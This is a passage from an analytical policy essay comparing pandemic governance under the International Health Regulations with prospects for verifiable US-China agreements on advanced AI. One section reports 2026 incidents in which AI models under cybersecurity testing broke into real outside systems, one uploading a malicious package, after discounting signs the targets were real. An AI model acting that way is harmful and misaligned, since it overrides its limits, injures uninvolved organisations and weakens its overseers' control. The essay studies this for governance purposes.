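*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) made the game more realistic by having 240 people in groups of six play ten rounds, so that they could see what the others paid. Groups that knew the threshold had an average 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42 per cent for groups that did not. Some of the uncertain groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to within 30 per cent made no real difference, but narrowing it to within 10 per cent clearly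 raised contributions and lifted the chance of success to 61 per cent. With only ten groups of each kind, however, the improvement in success could be due to chance. The study also cites evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, so even a vague warning is more useful than no warning.

In one respect, these games make states look better at cooperating than they are, because all the players received the same information and the exact odds, and nobody could claim that there was no threshold. Governments disagree about whether AI has such a threshold.

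The games also fit climate change better than AI because emissions add up, whereas a single AI developer might cross a dangerous line alone. If everyone knew where that line was, no state would want to cross it, whatever its rivals did, so states would hardly need to trust each other. They lose this protection when they don't know where the line is. Suppose it is equally likely to lie at any of the next 100 steps of AI progress, and crossing it would do 80 units of harm to each of two rival states. The expected harm to each from the next step is then 0.8 units. A state that gains an advantage worth 1 unit from the step will take it, even though the expected harm to the two states together is 1.6 units. If the line lay within the next ten steps, the expected harm to the state would be 8 units, and it would stop.

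In this example, each step is more dangerous than the one before, because the line must be somewhere among the steps that remain. After 50 safe steps, the risk of the next one has doubled. After a long run without a disaster, governments may instead conclude that the line is far away or imaginary.

### Uncertainty about who would win

A state may also be unsure whether it would win a race, and this uncertainty can favour restraint. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause is easier to maintain when chance plays a larger part in who wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a similar result with a model in which two states choose how careful to be. A state gains much less by cutting corners when luck matters more and a small lead no longer almost guarantees victory, so the race is usually safer.

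In their model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close sacrifice safety to get ahead. On balance, this openness makes the race safer, except where small leads are decisive. The race for the atomic bomb resulted partly from ignorance about a rival. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

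However, people who are behind may take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race between two players in which risky choices brought faster progress. Falling behind pushed players towards those choices, even though they bore the accumulated risks themselves. A competitor that is behind and can impose its risks on everyone has even less reason to be careful.

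Governments have less reason to hold back from an AI race if they are unsure how dangerous it is, and less to gain from racing if they are unsure they would win. Cooperation would be easiest if they knew exactly where disaster began and had no idea who would come first. But the same evidence often bears on both questions. When an AI model breaks into a well-defended network in a test, a government learns that the model may be dangerous and also how useful it would be.

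### The break-ins of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned because they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

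Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed one, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and so did Google, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026). OpenAI's agents had been involved in the Hugging Face incident.

These incidents make it hard to maintain that AI systems never do serious things their developers did not intend, but they do not settle the larger dispute. A sceptic can say that engineers told the models to attack and then forgot to disconnect them, that nobody died, and that the companies could still switch the models off. A pessimist can answer that the models had evidence that the targets were real but carried on, and that later models will be better at attacking. The break-ins make it more plausible that a dangerous threshold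 exists, but they hardly help to locate it, and in the experiments only a precise warning helped much. It is unclear whether the break-ins changed expert forecasts, because the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed seven weeks before Anthropic's first disclosure.

### From concern to commitment

Most Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64 per cent held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll, reported in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), found 73 per cent somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned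 that AI might cause human extinction. The two questions were worded differently, so the true rise may be smaller than 30 points. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Europe and North America more nervous about AI, and people in Asia and Latin America more excited.

President Trump's position changed several times in the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, Associated Press, September 2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence, and in early November he conditionally approved of guardrails. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, November 2026).

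Official language in China has also become more alarmed. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet (quoted in *Trump on superintelligence*, LessWrong, November 2026). The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026).

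These statements matter because a government that calls the danger a hoax cannot easily negotiate about it. But essays do not set policy, and governments can quickly drop policies they have not committed to keeping. For example, Roussel and colleagues cited the safety institutes as a sign of growing concern, but *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reports that the British and American institutes were renamed within two years. It also reports that the 2025 AI summit had replaced "safety" with "action" and struck many attendees as a trade show.

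The American government uses binding powers over AI when it wants to. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This may have reduced the risk of misuse, but it restricted who could use the models, not how powerful the next ones could be. Neither the United States nor China has made a binding commitment to the other to limit the power of its future models. Their statements resemble the pledges of Barrett and Dannenberg's students, which cost nothing to make and gave the other players very little information while the threshold was uncertain.

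### Whether change needs a crisis

Concern may lead to commitments only after a disaster. Chesterman argues that major change to global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station supports this view. Chatham House credits it with forcing states to accept binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. But it helped that the IAEA already existed and gave the two blocs somewhere to negotiate, that nobody could ignore radiation drifting across borders, and that the conventions required relatively little, since no state had to give up nuclear power.

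Protection of the ozone layer is a counterexample, and Chesterman acknowledges that governments acted swiftly. In 1985 scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. The discovery was a shock, but it came from measurements rather than a catastrophe, and governments acted mainly to prevent cancers and other harm that had yet to occur.

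Besides fear, the protocol relied on restricting trade with countries that stayed out, as Barrett and Dannenberg explain. If a country loses more from these restrictions than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as the others do. That turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, even if nobody knows where the catastrophe begins. A similar rule for AI might deny advanced chips to countries outside an agreement. It would work better on smaller countries than on the United States and China. It would also be harder to accept than the ozone rules, because the most powerful AI, unlike the banned chemicals, has no good substitute.

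Even a crisis does not always lead to effective international cooperation. COVID-19 killed millions, but the Pandemic Agreement that followed still cannot operate. In the WannaCry attack of 2017, attackers used malicious software to lock people's files and demand a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost about $8 billion worldwide. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies afterwards, but Chatham House found that the attack led to very little international governance because no institution had the necessary authority or preparation. Since the AI incidents so far have also been intrusions into computer systems, WannaCry may be a better guide than Chernobyl to their effect on international governance.

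Chatham House concludes from such cases that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting change if the problem is undeniable, all major powers suffer equally, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist. These conditions come from a handful of cases examined with hindsight, so they are suggestive at best. An AI disaster could easily fail to meet them. If a Chinese model crippled American hospitals, or an American model crippled Chinese ones, the victims would blame the other country before they blamed the technology.

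### If the first disaster is the last

A smaller disaster may well come first. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Soares doubted that such warnings would change much, but some forecasters on the panel expected them to lead to protective rules before anything worse happened.

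Relying on lessons from a disaster assumes that a recoverable disaster will come before an irreversible one. After Chernobyl, governments could still negotiate and had decades to improve reactors. If an AI system escaped control on a large enough scale, there might be nobody left who could apply the lesson. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment learned where the threshold was only after making their choices, but they did not face a real catastrophe. An early warning would not fully solve the problem because, as Barrett and Dannenberg point out about the climate, warnings may never appear, may be false, or may arrive when few options remain.

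Waiting for a disaster also saves less work than it seems to. Crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create them from nothing, according to Chatham House, and the opportunity to act passes as attention moves elsewhere. Governments that planned to wait would therefore still need to prepare much of the agreement beforehand.

Rules written too early may forbid the wrong things. Chesterman cites David Collingridge's dilemma that new technologies are easiest to control at the start, when least is known about their risks, and hard to control by the time the risks are clear. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher suggest a way to act before the dispute is settled. They want work to begin immediately on an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They argue that even people who see no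 need for a halt should want one to be possible.

That asks less of governments than a halt would, though they may not see it that way. A state that expects to win the race has little reason to help build a switch that others could use, and Barnett and Scher admit that the system would be difficult to set up. Time may also be short, since the experts give even odds that the smaller disaster, if it happens at all, will come by 2035.

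## Reporting outbreaks and verifying AI agreements

The ability to halt AI development would be of little use if governments could not verify that their rivals had stopped. The rules on outbreaks require a state only to report what it has found, and even that reporting failed in Wuhan. An AI agreement would require a state to show that it is not building something, which is harder.

### What a state must report

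The IHR require a government to assess an unusual outbreak by asking whether it is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO. The WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the rules as amended, with these deadlines:

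| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| **Assess an event** | None |
| **Notify the WHO** | 24 hours after the assessment |
| **Answer the WHO's questions about a rumour** | 24 hours |
| **Report a risk found outside the country** | 24 hours, where practicable |

The lack of a deadline for the assessment weakens the duty to notify, because the 24 hours begin only when a government has finished assessing. Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand all proposed a 48-hour limit (WHO, 2023), but governments left it out of the article they adopted in 2024. An annex requires only that health systems be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

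The WHO has no right to inspect and cannot fine anyone. It can offer to help with an on-site assessment, but the government can refuse. The IAEA, by contrast, can inspect nuclear facilities and report violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

A government that reports an outbreak gets some protection, because the WHO normally must not make the information generally available to other states until, for example, it declares an emergency or confirms that the disease is spreading internationally.

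### Wuhan and southern Africa

The WHO first heard about the Wuhan outbreak from a non-governmental source, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The WHO asked China for confirmation on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January, later than the rules allow. The Academy attributes the WHO's late warnings about person-to-person spread largely to China's delay in releasing data.

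During the delay, senior WHO officials publicly praised China. Press investigations cited by the Academy suggest they had private doubts and hoped the praise would bring more data. The director-general already had the authority to signal that a state was not cooperating, but using it would have risked what cooperation there was.

It is hard to prove that China notified the WHO too late, because outsiders cannot tell when a government has finished its assessment. There is a stronger case that China broke a different rule, which requires governments to keep supplying timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed information after their first report.

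In November 2021, laboratories in Botswana and South Africa found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus, and South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November, as the rules require. Within days, Britain, the European Union, the United States and many others had restricted travel from the region. Dutch authorities later found the variant, by then called Omicron, in samples taken before South Africa's report. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it for being good at sequencing viruses. A country that was not looking for new variants could have had Omicron without facing a ban.

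### Why a government may wait

A government that wants to stop a disease may still do better by reporting it late. To take an invented example, suppose doctors find a cluster of cases with a 10 per cent chance of being the start of a dangerous outbreak. If the government reports it at once, other countries impose travel bans, and the government loses 5 units. If it waits two weeks, it will know whether the danger is real. It avoids the bans if the danger isn't real, but otherwise it loses 5 units from the bans and another 20 because the disease has had longer to spread. Its average loss from waiting is therefore 2.5 units, half the loss from reporting at once. If the delay also makes other countries lose 200 units whenever the outbreak is real, their average loss is 20, but the government has no reason to count it.

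This government would report at once only if it thought the chance of a dangerous outbreak was above one in five. That threshold would fall to one in eleven if milder bans or compensation reduced the cost of reporting to 2, or if governments faced a penalty of 30 for reporting real outbreaks late. The IHR tell states to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but provide neither compensation nor penalties.

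The 2024 amendments changed this only slightly. They took effect for most states on 19 September 2025, though the United States rejected them. The amendments, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to have a national authority to coordinate its compliance. States now "should", rather than "may", keep the WHO informed about events they do not yet understand well enough to assess. Likewise, the WHO now "should" tell other states what it knows if a government refuses help and the danger is great enough.

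A country under a travel ban can now ask the WHO's director-general to help arrange confidential talks with the country that imposed it. The WHO also has a new duty to help states get vaccines and other supplies in an emergency, which may make governments slightly more willing to report outbreaks. But a new committee to oversee the rules must be "non-adversarial, non-punitive", so a government that doesn't report an outbreak still risks little more than embarrassment.

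### Inspections that reveal too much

A state could expose its secrets by showing that it is complying with an AI agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that fear of cheating only partly explains why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also see things they didn't come to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

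Inspections must therefore reveal enough to show that the inspected state is complying, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

Suppose a state would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught. It will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 60 per cent. If satellites and spies already provide that, the two sides need no inspectors. If they provide only 30 per cent, inspectors have to raise it to 60. But suppose any inspection that raised the chance above 50 per cent would also expose the state's defences. Then no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they go on arming even though both would prefer a deal.

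In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. By the same logic, even an enormous prize for winning the AI race would not rule out an agreement. The obstacle would be whatever else inspectors learned while checking compliance.

Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Without those inspections, nobody could be sure the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited their battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

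Outbreak reporting rarely risks exposing military secrets, because a hospital ward holds few of them. Laboratories are the exception, and China quickly rejected an American request for a further WHO study of where the COVID-19 virus came from. Governments could encourage honest outbreak reports by making travel bans milder, but an AI agreement would need inspections that expose fewer secrets.

### Two features of a technology

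Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why inspection is riskier for some technologies than for others. In their account, the risk depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to see more if the uses look alike, and they learn more about activities the agreement doesn't cover if the technology is widely integrated. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of indistinguishable uses and wide integration a "dead zone" for arms control.

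They classified 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. Drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, satellites since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953 all fell into the dead zone. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly violated it until defectors revealed the programme. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose companies' proprietary information.

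The table places four examples on both dimensions. The virus sample entry follows from Vaynman and Volpe's view of biotechnology, and the superintelligence entry follows from an argument by Katzke and Futerman.

| | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Integration | Prospect for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Virus sample** | No | Deep in the civilian economy | Poor |
| **Nuclear plant** | No | Slight | Workable, if intrusive |
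| **General AI model** | No | Deep in both economy and armed forces | Poor |
| **Superintelligence project** | Probably | Slight until it succeeds | Good, if it stays separate |

A virus sample can help make a vaccine or a weapon, and the equipment for both is common in industry. This overlap matters for a ban on biological weapons but much less for the International Health Regulations (IHR), since a government can report an outbreak without proving what its laboratories are for. The dispute over virus samples is about what countries should receive for sharing them rather than about inspection.

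A nuclear plant is as ambiguous as a virus sample, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. States still accept inspectors, who learn little there about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would reassure the Soviets that West Germany was not building a bomb.

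AI models are not isolated in this way. The same model may write advertisements and help plan air strikes, and inspectors who examined it closely enough to tell which it was doing might learn a lot about both uses. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe therefore dismiss the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI". They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel with its own technical standards, which might require military AI to carry digital watermarks or run on separate hardware.

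States have made military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart before. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as nuclear missiles. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the two sides could limit them without inspections. But labeling military AI would not show whether a civilian company was about to lose control of its system.

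The 2023 findings may also not apply well to AI, because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as electricity, and they now describe AI as a technology of that kind. They acknowledge that states had little to gain from limiting the technologies they left out. States might have a great deal to gain from limiting AI, so the lack of past agreements on general-purpose technologies is weaker evidence about the prospects for AI agreements than it seems.

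Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general, but they think it would have a better chance with a project to build superintelligence. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI, and the economy could not depend on superintelligence before it existed. States could also keep these projects off the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn less about military AI.

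That describes a separate government project better than it describes today's AI companies, which train their strongest models to sell them. A project that might lead to superintelligence could look like work on the next commercial product. A treaty could avoid part of this difficulty by limiting the size of training projects, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then have to measure computing power instead of guessing at intentions.

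### Whether outsiders can check a large AI project

The argument that AI agreements can be verified rests on the physical scale of AI development. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, a lot of electricity, and cooling and networking equipment. Katzke and Futerman argue that other states could see the construction by satellite without learning anything they could not already find out. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could add to the evidence. Imperfect monitoring would be enough if the trust threshold were as low as Katzke and Futerman's one in nine.

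*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) tests the idea on an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power on listed chips. Companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter, and a joint secretariat would check these against chip inventories. Some chips might also use cryptography to prove how much computation they had done without revealing what it was for. The agreement would warn each side of the other's large training runs without limiting them, so it would be less demanding than a pause. Even so, a government that expected a lasting advantage from a small lead would have no reason to join.

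The first argument against limits on computing power is that computing power is only a stand-in for ability, and better algorithms reduce how much of it a given ability requires. If that requirement fell to a third of its previous level each year, a limit that just covers a dangerous project today would have to fall to a ninth of its current level in two years and a twenty-seventh in three. It would then cover many more ordinary data centres, and inspectors would see much more of the economy. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities from extra computing after training, which a rule about training runs would miss.

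Developers may also learn to split a large training run across several sites, companies or countries. Only someone who could combine the records would then be able to see the run's full size, and two governments trying to verify an agreement would need help from every country that hosted part of the work. Katzke and Futerman concede that distributed training and better algorithms could make their proposal harder to carry out.

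A finished model is even harder to monitor, because it is a file that its owner can copy and use internally without releasing it. Daley points out that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information too late to serve as a warning. Inspectors would have to check the training while it was under way.

Daley's main worry is that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which make the first state fear espionage more. AI speeds up the cycle because it can both find violations in the data and infer secrets from it.

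Technical analysis alone cannot determine how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither government based its number on a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

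Daley proposes that states and companies start testing verification methods before they negotiate, and measure what each method reveals besides compliance. Recent research has reduced leaks of this extra information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent when it developed much of the monitoring for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests. That work took two decades, which is probably far too long for AI.

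Better technology would not be enough without political will, and Katzke and Futerman consider the lack of will the larger barrier. A New Books Network summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* describes how a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. Even when leaders are willing, the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets limits what they can sign.

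### Which is harder to monitor

Outbreaks are hardest to monitor at the start and become easier with time, while for AI projects the order is roughly the reverse:

| Stage | Outbreak | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Before it begins** | Nobody knows where to look | Large data centres are visible |
| **Early on** | Local doctors and officials know first | Records and power use can show a large training run |
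| **Later** | Patients appear in other countries | A finished model may show no outward sign |

A government can hide an outbreak for only a short time. Thailand reported a case of the new coronavirus on 13 January 2020, a week before China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. No comparable process exposes a hidden AI model, which may be discovered only when someone uses it, leaks it or loses control of it.

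Overall, AI is harder to monitor than pandemics, especially once a model exists. But the construction of data centres and the training of very large models may be easier to monitor than the first days of an outbreak, because inspectors would know in advance which sites to watch, whereas a new virus can appear in almost any town.

If states miss that stage, they can still monitor how AI systems behave. Vaynman and Volpe recommend managing behaviour for technologies in the dead zone, and a duty to report AI incidents, modelled on the IHR, would be one way to begin. Those who report honestly would need better protection than southern Africa received. The duty would also apply only after something had gone wrong, which may be acceptable for a break-in but not for a system that nobody can switch off.

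Preventing that kind of disaster means monitoring AI while developers are still building it. Governments know least about the risks at that stage, which is part of Collingridge's dilemma, so they have the weakest grounds for asking a rival to let inspectors in.

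## Which political explanations of the COVID-19 failure apply to AI

Asking for inspectors and letting them in are political decisions. Scholars of international relations have also mostly attributed the failure of 2020 to politics, citing the rivalry between the United States and China, the absence of American leadership, weak international institutions, and domestic politics (nationalism and leaders' habit of blaming someone else). Johnson (2020), in *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis*, argued that little of this was specific to the virus, because states are always tempted to blame international organisations, put narrow or short-term interests first, and argue about whether to trust experts. Johnson expected similar behaviour in the next crisis unless a resolute leader prevented it. Some of these causes should hinder cooperation more with AI than they did with the virus, but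 others may hinder it less.

### Rivalry over health and over AI

A government that sees another as a rival may refuse a deal that would help both, because it dislikes how much the other would gain. Suppose a health agreement is worth 3 to the United States and 4 to China, and each government subtracts a fraction k of the other's gain from its own. The agreement is then worth 3 − 4k to the United States, which refuses it once k is above three quarters. If both countries gained 3, they would both accept the agreement at any k below 1, so rivals find it easier to agree when they gain equally.

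According to Welsh, the superpowers' rivalry did not directly affect health cooperation in this way during the Cold War, and relations between the great powers were still favourable during the SARS and 2009 influenza outbreaks, but by 2020 they no longer were. Johnson recalls that a UN Security Council resolution on COVID-19 stalled for months because China insisted that it endorse the WHO and the United States insisted that it not mention the WHO. The two countries were fighting over status, which one side can usually gain only at the other's expense. Neither would have lost lives or money by giving way.

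Rivalry explains the paralysis of the Security Council much better than it explains the scramble for masks, because allies treated one another badly too. European governments withheld medical equipment from one another in the spring of 2020, and many of the rich countries that competed for early vaccines were allies.

With AI, the rivals are competing for the technology itself. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *IO COVID-19 Online Supplemental Issue Coming Soon*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that COVID-19 might matter at the margins but would not fundamentally change the distribution of power or interests. Advanced AI might greatly change the distribution of power, so governments have more reason to care who gets ahead.

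This affects policies such as American export controls on chips, which Roberts and colleagues describe as intended to hinder China's AI development. Suppose a control costs American chipmakers 1 in lost sales and sets China back by 3. The control is then worth −1 + 3k to the United States, which gains if k is above one third. If k is one half, the United States would still sign the health agreement but would also impose the chip control. Governments that banned mask exports in 2020 wanted the masks for their own people, whereas a chip control works by leaving the rival worse off.

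The controls can be loosened, as they were when Nvidia was permitted to sell H200 chips to China. They could even help cooperation, because a government can offer to lift a restriction in return for restraint. It loses that bargaining power if it lifts the restriction for other reasons, such as helping Nvidia's sales. For now, rivalry will probably damage cooperation on AI more than it damaged cooperation on health.

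### Agreements between enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals too, and they limited their nuclear weapons because each feared what the other could do. A shared danger makes an agreement more robust. If the agreement in the example also spared each country an expected loss of 6, the United States would gain 9 and the other country 10, and the United States would accept it as long as k was below nine tenths.

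Fear alone was not enough, however. Welsh's account of past treaties suggests several other conditions, which AI meets only in part:

| What helped | Precedent | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared fear of the weapon** | Both superpowers saw nuclear war as a threat to their existence | Concern is growing, but the governments have no agreed view of the danger |
| **A way to check** | Both preferred no treaty to one they could not verify | Data centres are visible, finished models are not |
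| **Few people to persuade** | A small group of officials could carry out the agreements | Few companies build the best models, but many are private |
| **A common worry about others** | China's 1964 nuclear test pushed the superpowers towards the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Both have reason to keep dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists |
| **Equal obligations** | Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must destroy its arsenal | An equal freeze would leave the United States ahead |

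The leading powers' shared worry about others is probably the most useful of these for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly kept other countries from getting the bomb, in return for access to civilian nuclear energy, and did not require the United States and the Soviet Union to disarm first. A similar AI agreement would not require either leading power to fall behind, but it would do more to limit misuse than to limit the race between them.

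Agreements between the two strongest powers can also spread to other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy chemical weapons, and Welsh credits that agreement with giving momentum to the worldwide convention two years later. The precedent gives some support for starting with an agreement between the two powers. It is weaker evidence that they would give up something they value, since chemical weapons were of limited military use and the Cold War was ending.

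What governments fear matters most. A nuclear war would probably have destroyed the side that started it, so each superpower had reason to fear its own weapons as well as the other's. A government can hope that its own superintelligence would obey it, and while it believes this, fear of a rival gives it a reason to build faster. Only fear of losing control gives it the motive that the Cold War treaties relied on.

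### The talks of 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI despite their rivalry. Their negotiators discussed it in September during trade consultations, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. President Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

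The United States and China did not agree on what to call their dialogue on AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue", according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House even said that the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Each government used its own name and they went ahead, unlike in the G7's quarrel over the "Wuhan virus".

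The commercial terms of the visit were more specific than those for the AI channel. China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and each side promised better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Under the International Health Regulations, governments at least know which outbreaks they must report. Southern Africa suffered for reporting Omicron, and a government that reports an AI incident may suffer too, because it tells a rival about a weakness in its systems.

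On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a somewhat wider programme, in which he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This could be valuable even if the race continued, since each country would be safer if the other tested its models well. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

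That promise is open to broad interpretation. In the war on Iran, the Maven system averaged about one target every 86 seconds. An officer who approves targets at that speed is involved in the decision but may not have time to question it. The two governments would also struggle to check each other's compliance, because outsiders cannot easily see how an army makes a decision.

Welsh recommended that the two powers look for "islands of agreement" that could later support wider negotiations, and the dialogue may become one of these islands. So far it covers warnings, testing and the conduct of war, and its announced terms do not limit how powerful an AI system either country may build.

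### A leader with more to lose

Johnson argues that international cooperation often needs a leading state willing to take on special burdens. For decades the United States did this by binding itself to rules and institutions, hoping to prolong its leadership in return. In 2020, during the pandemic, it moved to end its funding of the WHO, which was the organization's largest source of money. A senior WHO employee told Johnson that this signalled to other countries that "multilateralism isn't the answer".

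President Biden took the United States back into the WHO, but President Trump ordered another withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026, according to the Chinese-language *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤* (Lin, 2026). The WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and its headquarters departments from 76 to 34. It had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025 and lost about a quarter of them within six months.

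China has replaced little of this money, which suggests that a country that wants influence in an institution may still not want to pay for it. China became the largest payer of compulsory dues, but its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years. By October 2026, Lin reported, there was still no record of a payment.

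The timing of the vaccine shortage weakens this explanation. Rich countries bought ahead of COVAX mostly in 2020 and 2021, and the vaccine gap between rich and poor countries was widest after Biden had brought the United States back into the WHO. American leadership in health had also not always gone through the WHO. Welsh notes that the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, begun in 2003, worked through agreements with individual countries. A president who favoured international institutions might have avoided the worst quarrels of 2020 but would probably still have vaccinated Americans first.

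The United States has more power to set terms for other countries in AI than it had in health. Its companies make the best models, and it can restrict access to chips, computing services and its own market. No country could have made the world follow a health policy in 2020, but an American decision about chips affects almost everyone who wants to build advanced AI.

The United States is also less willing to use that power for restraint. Leading in health cost it fairly little money, whereas leading by example in AI could make it lose its lead. When Trump and Xi agreed on the alert channel in September, Trump said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He used "leadership" to mean being ahead, whereas Johnson uses it to mean bearing burdens on behalf of others.

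Chatham House goes further and argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies through international agreements, since it can regulate them at home. This argument is persuasive for harms that American companies cause in America. But American law cannot make Chinese developers careful, so a US government that feared foreign AI would have a reason to accept limits on its own companies in exchange for limits on Chinese ones.

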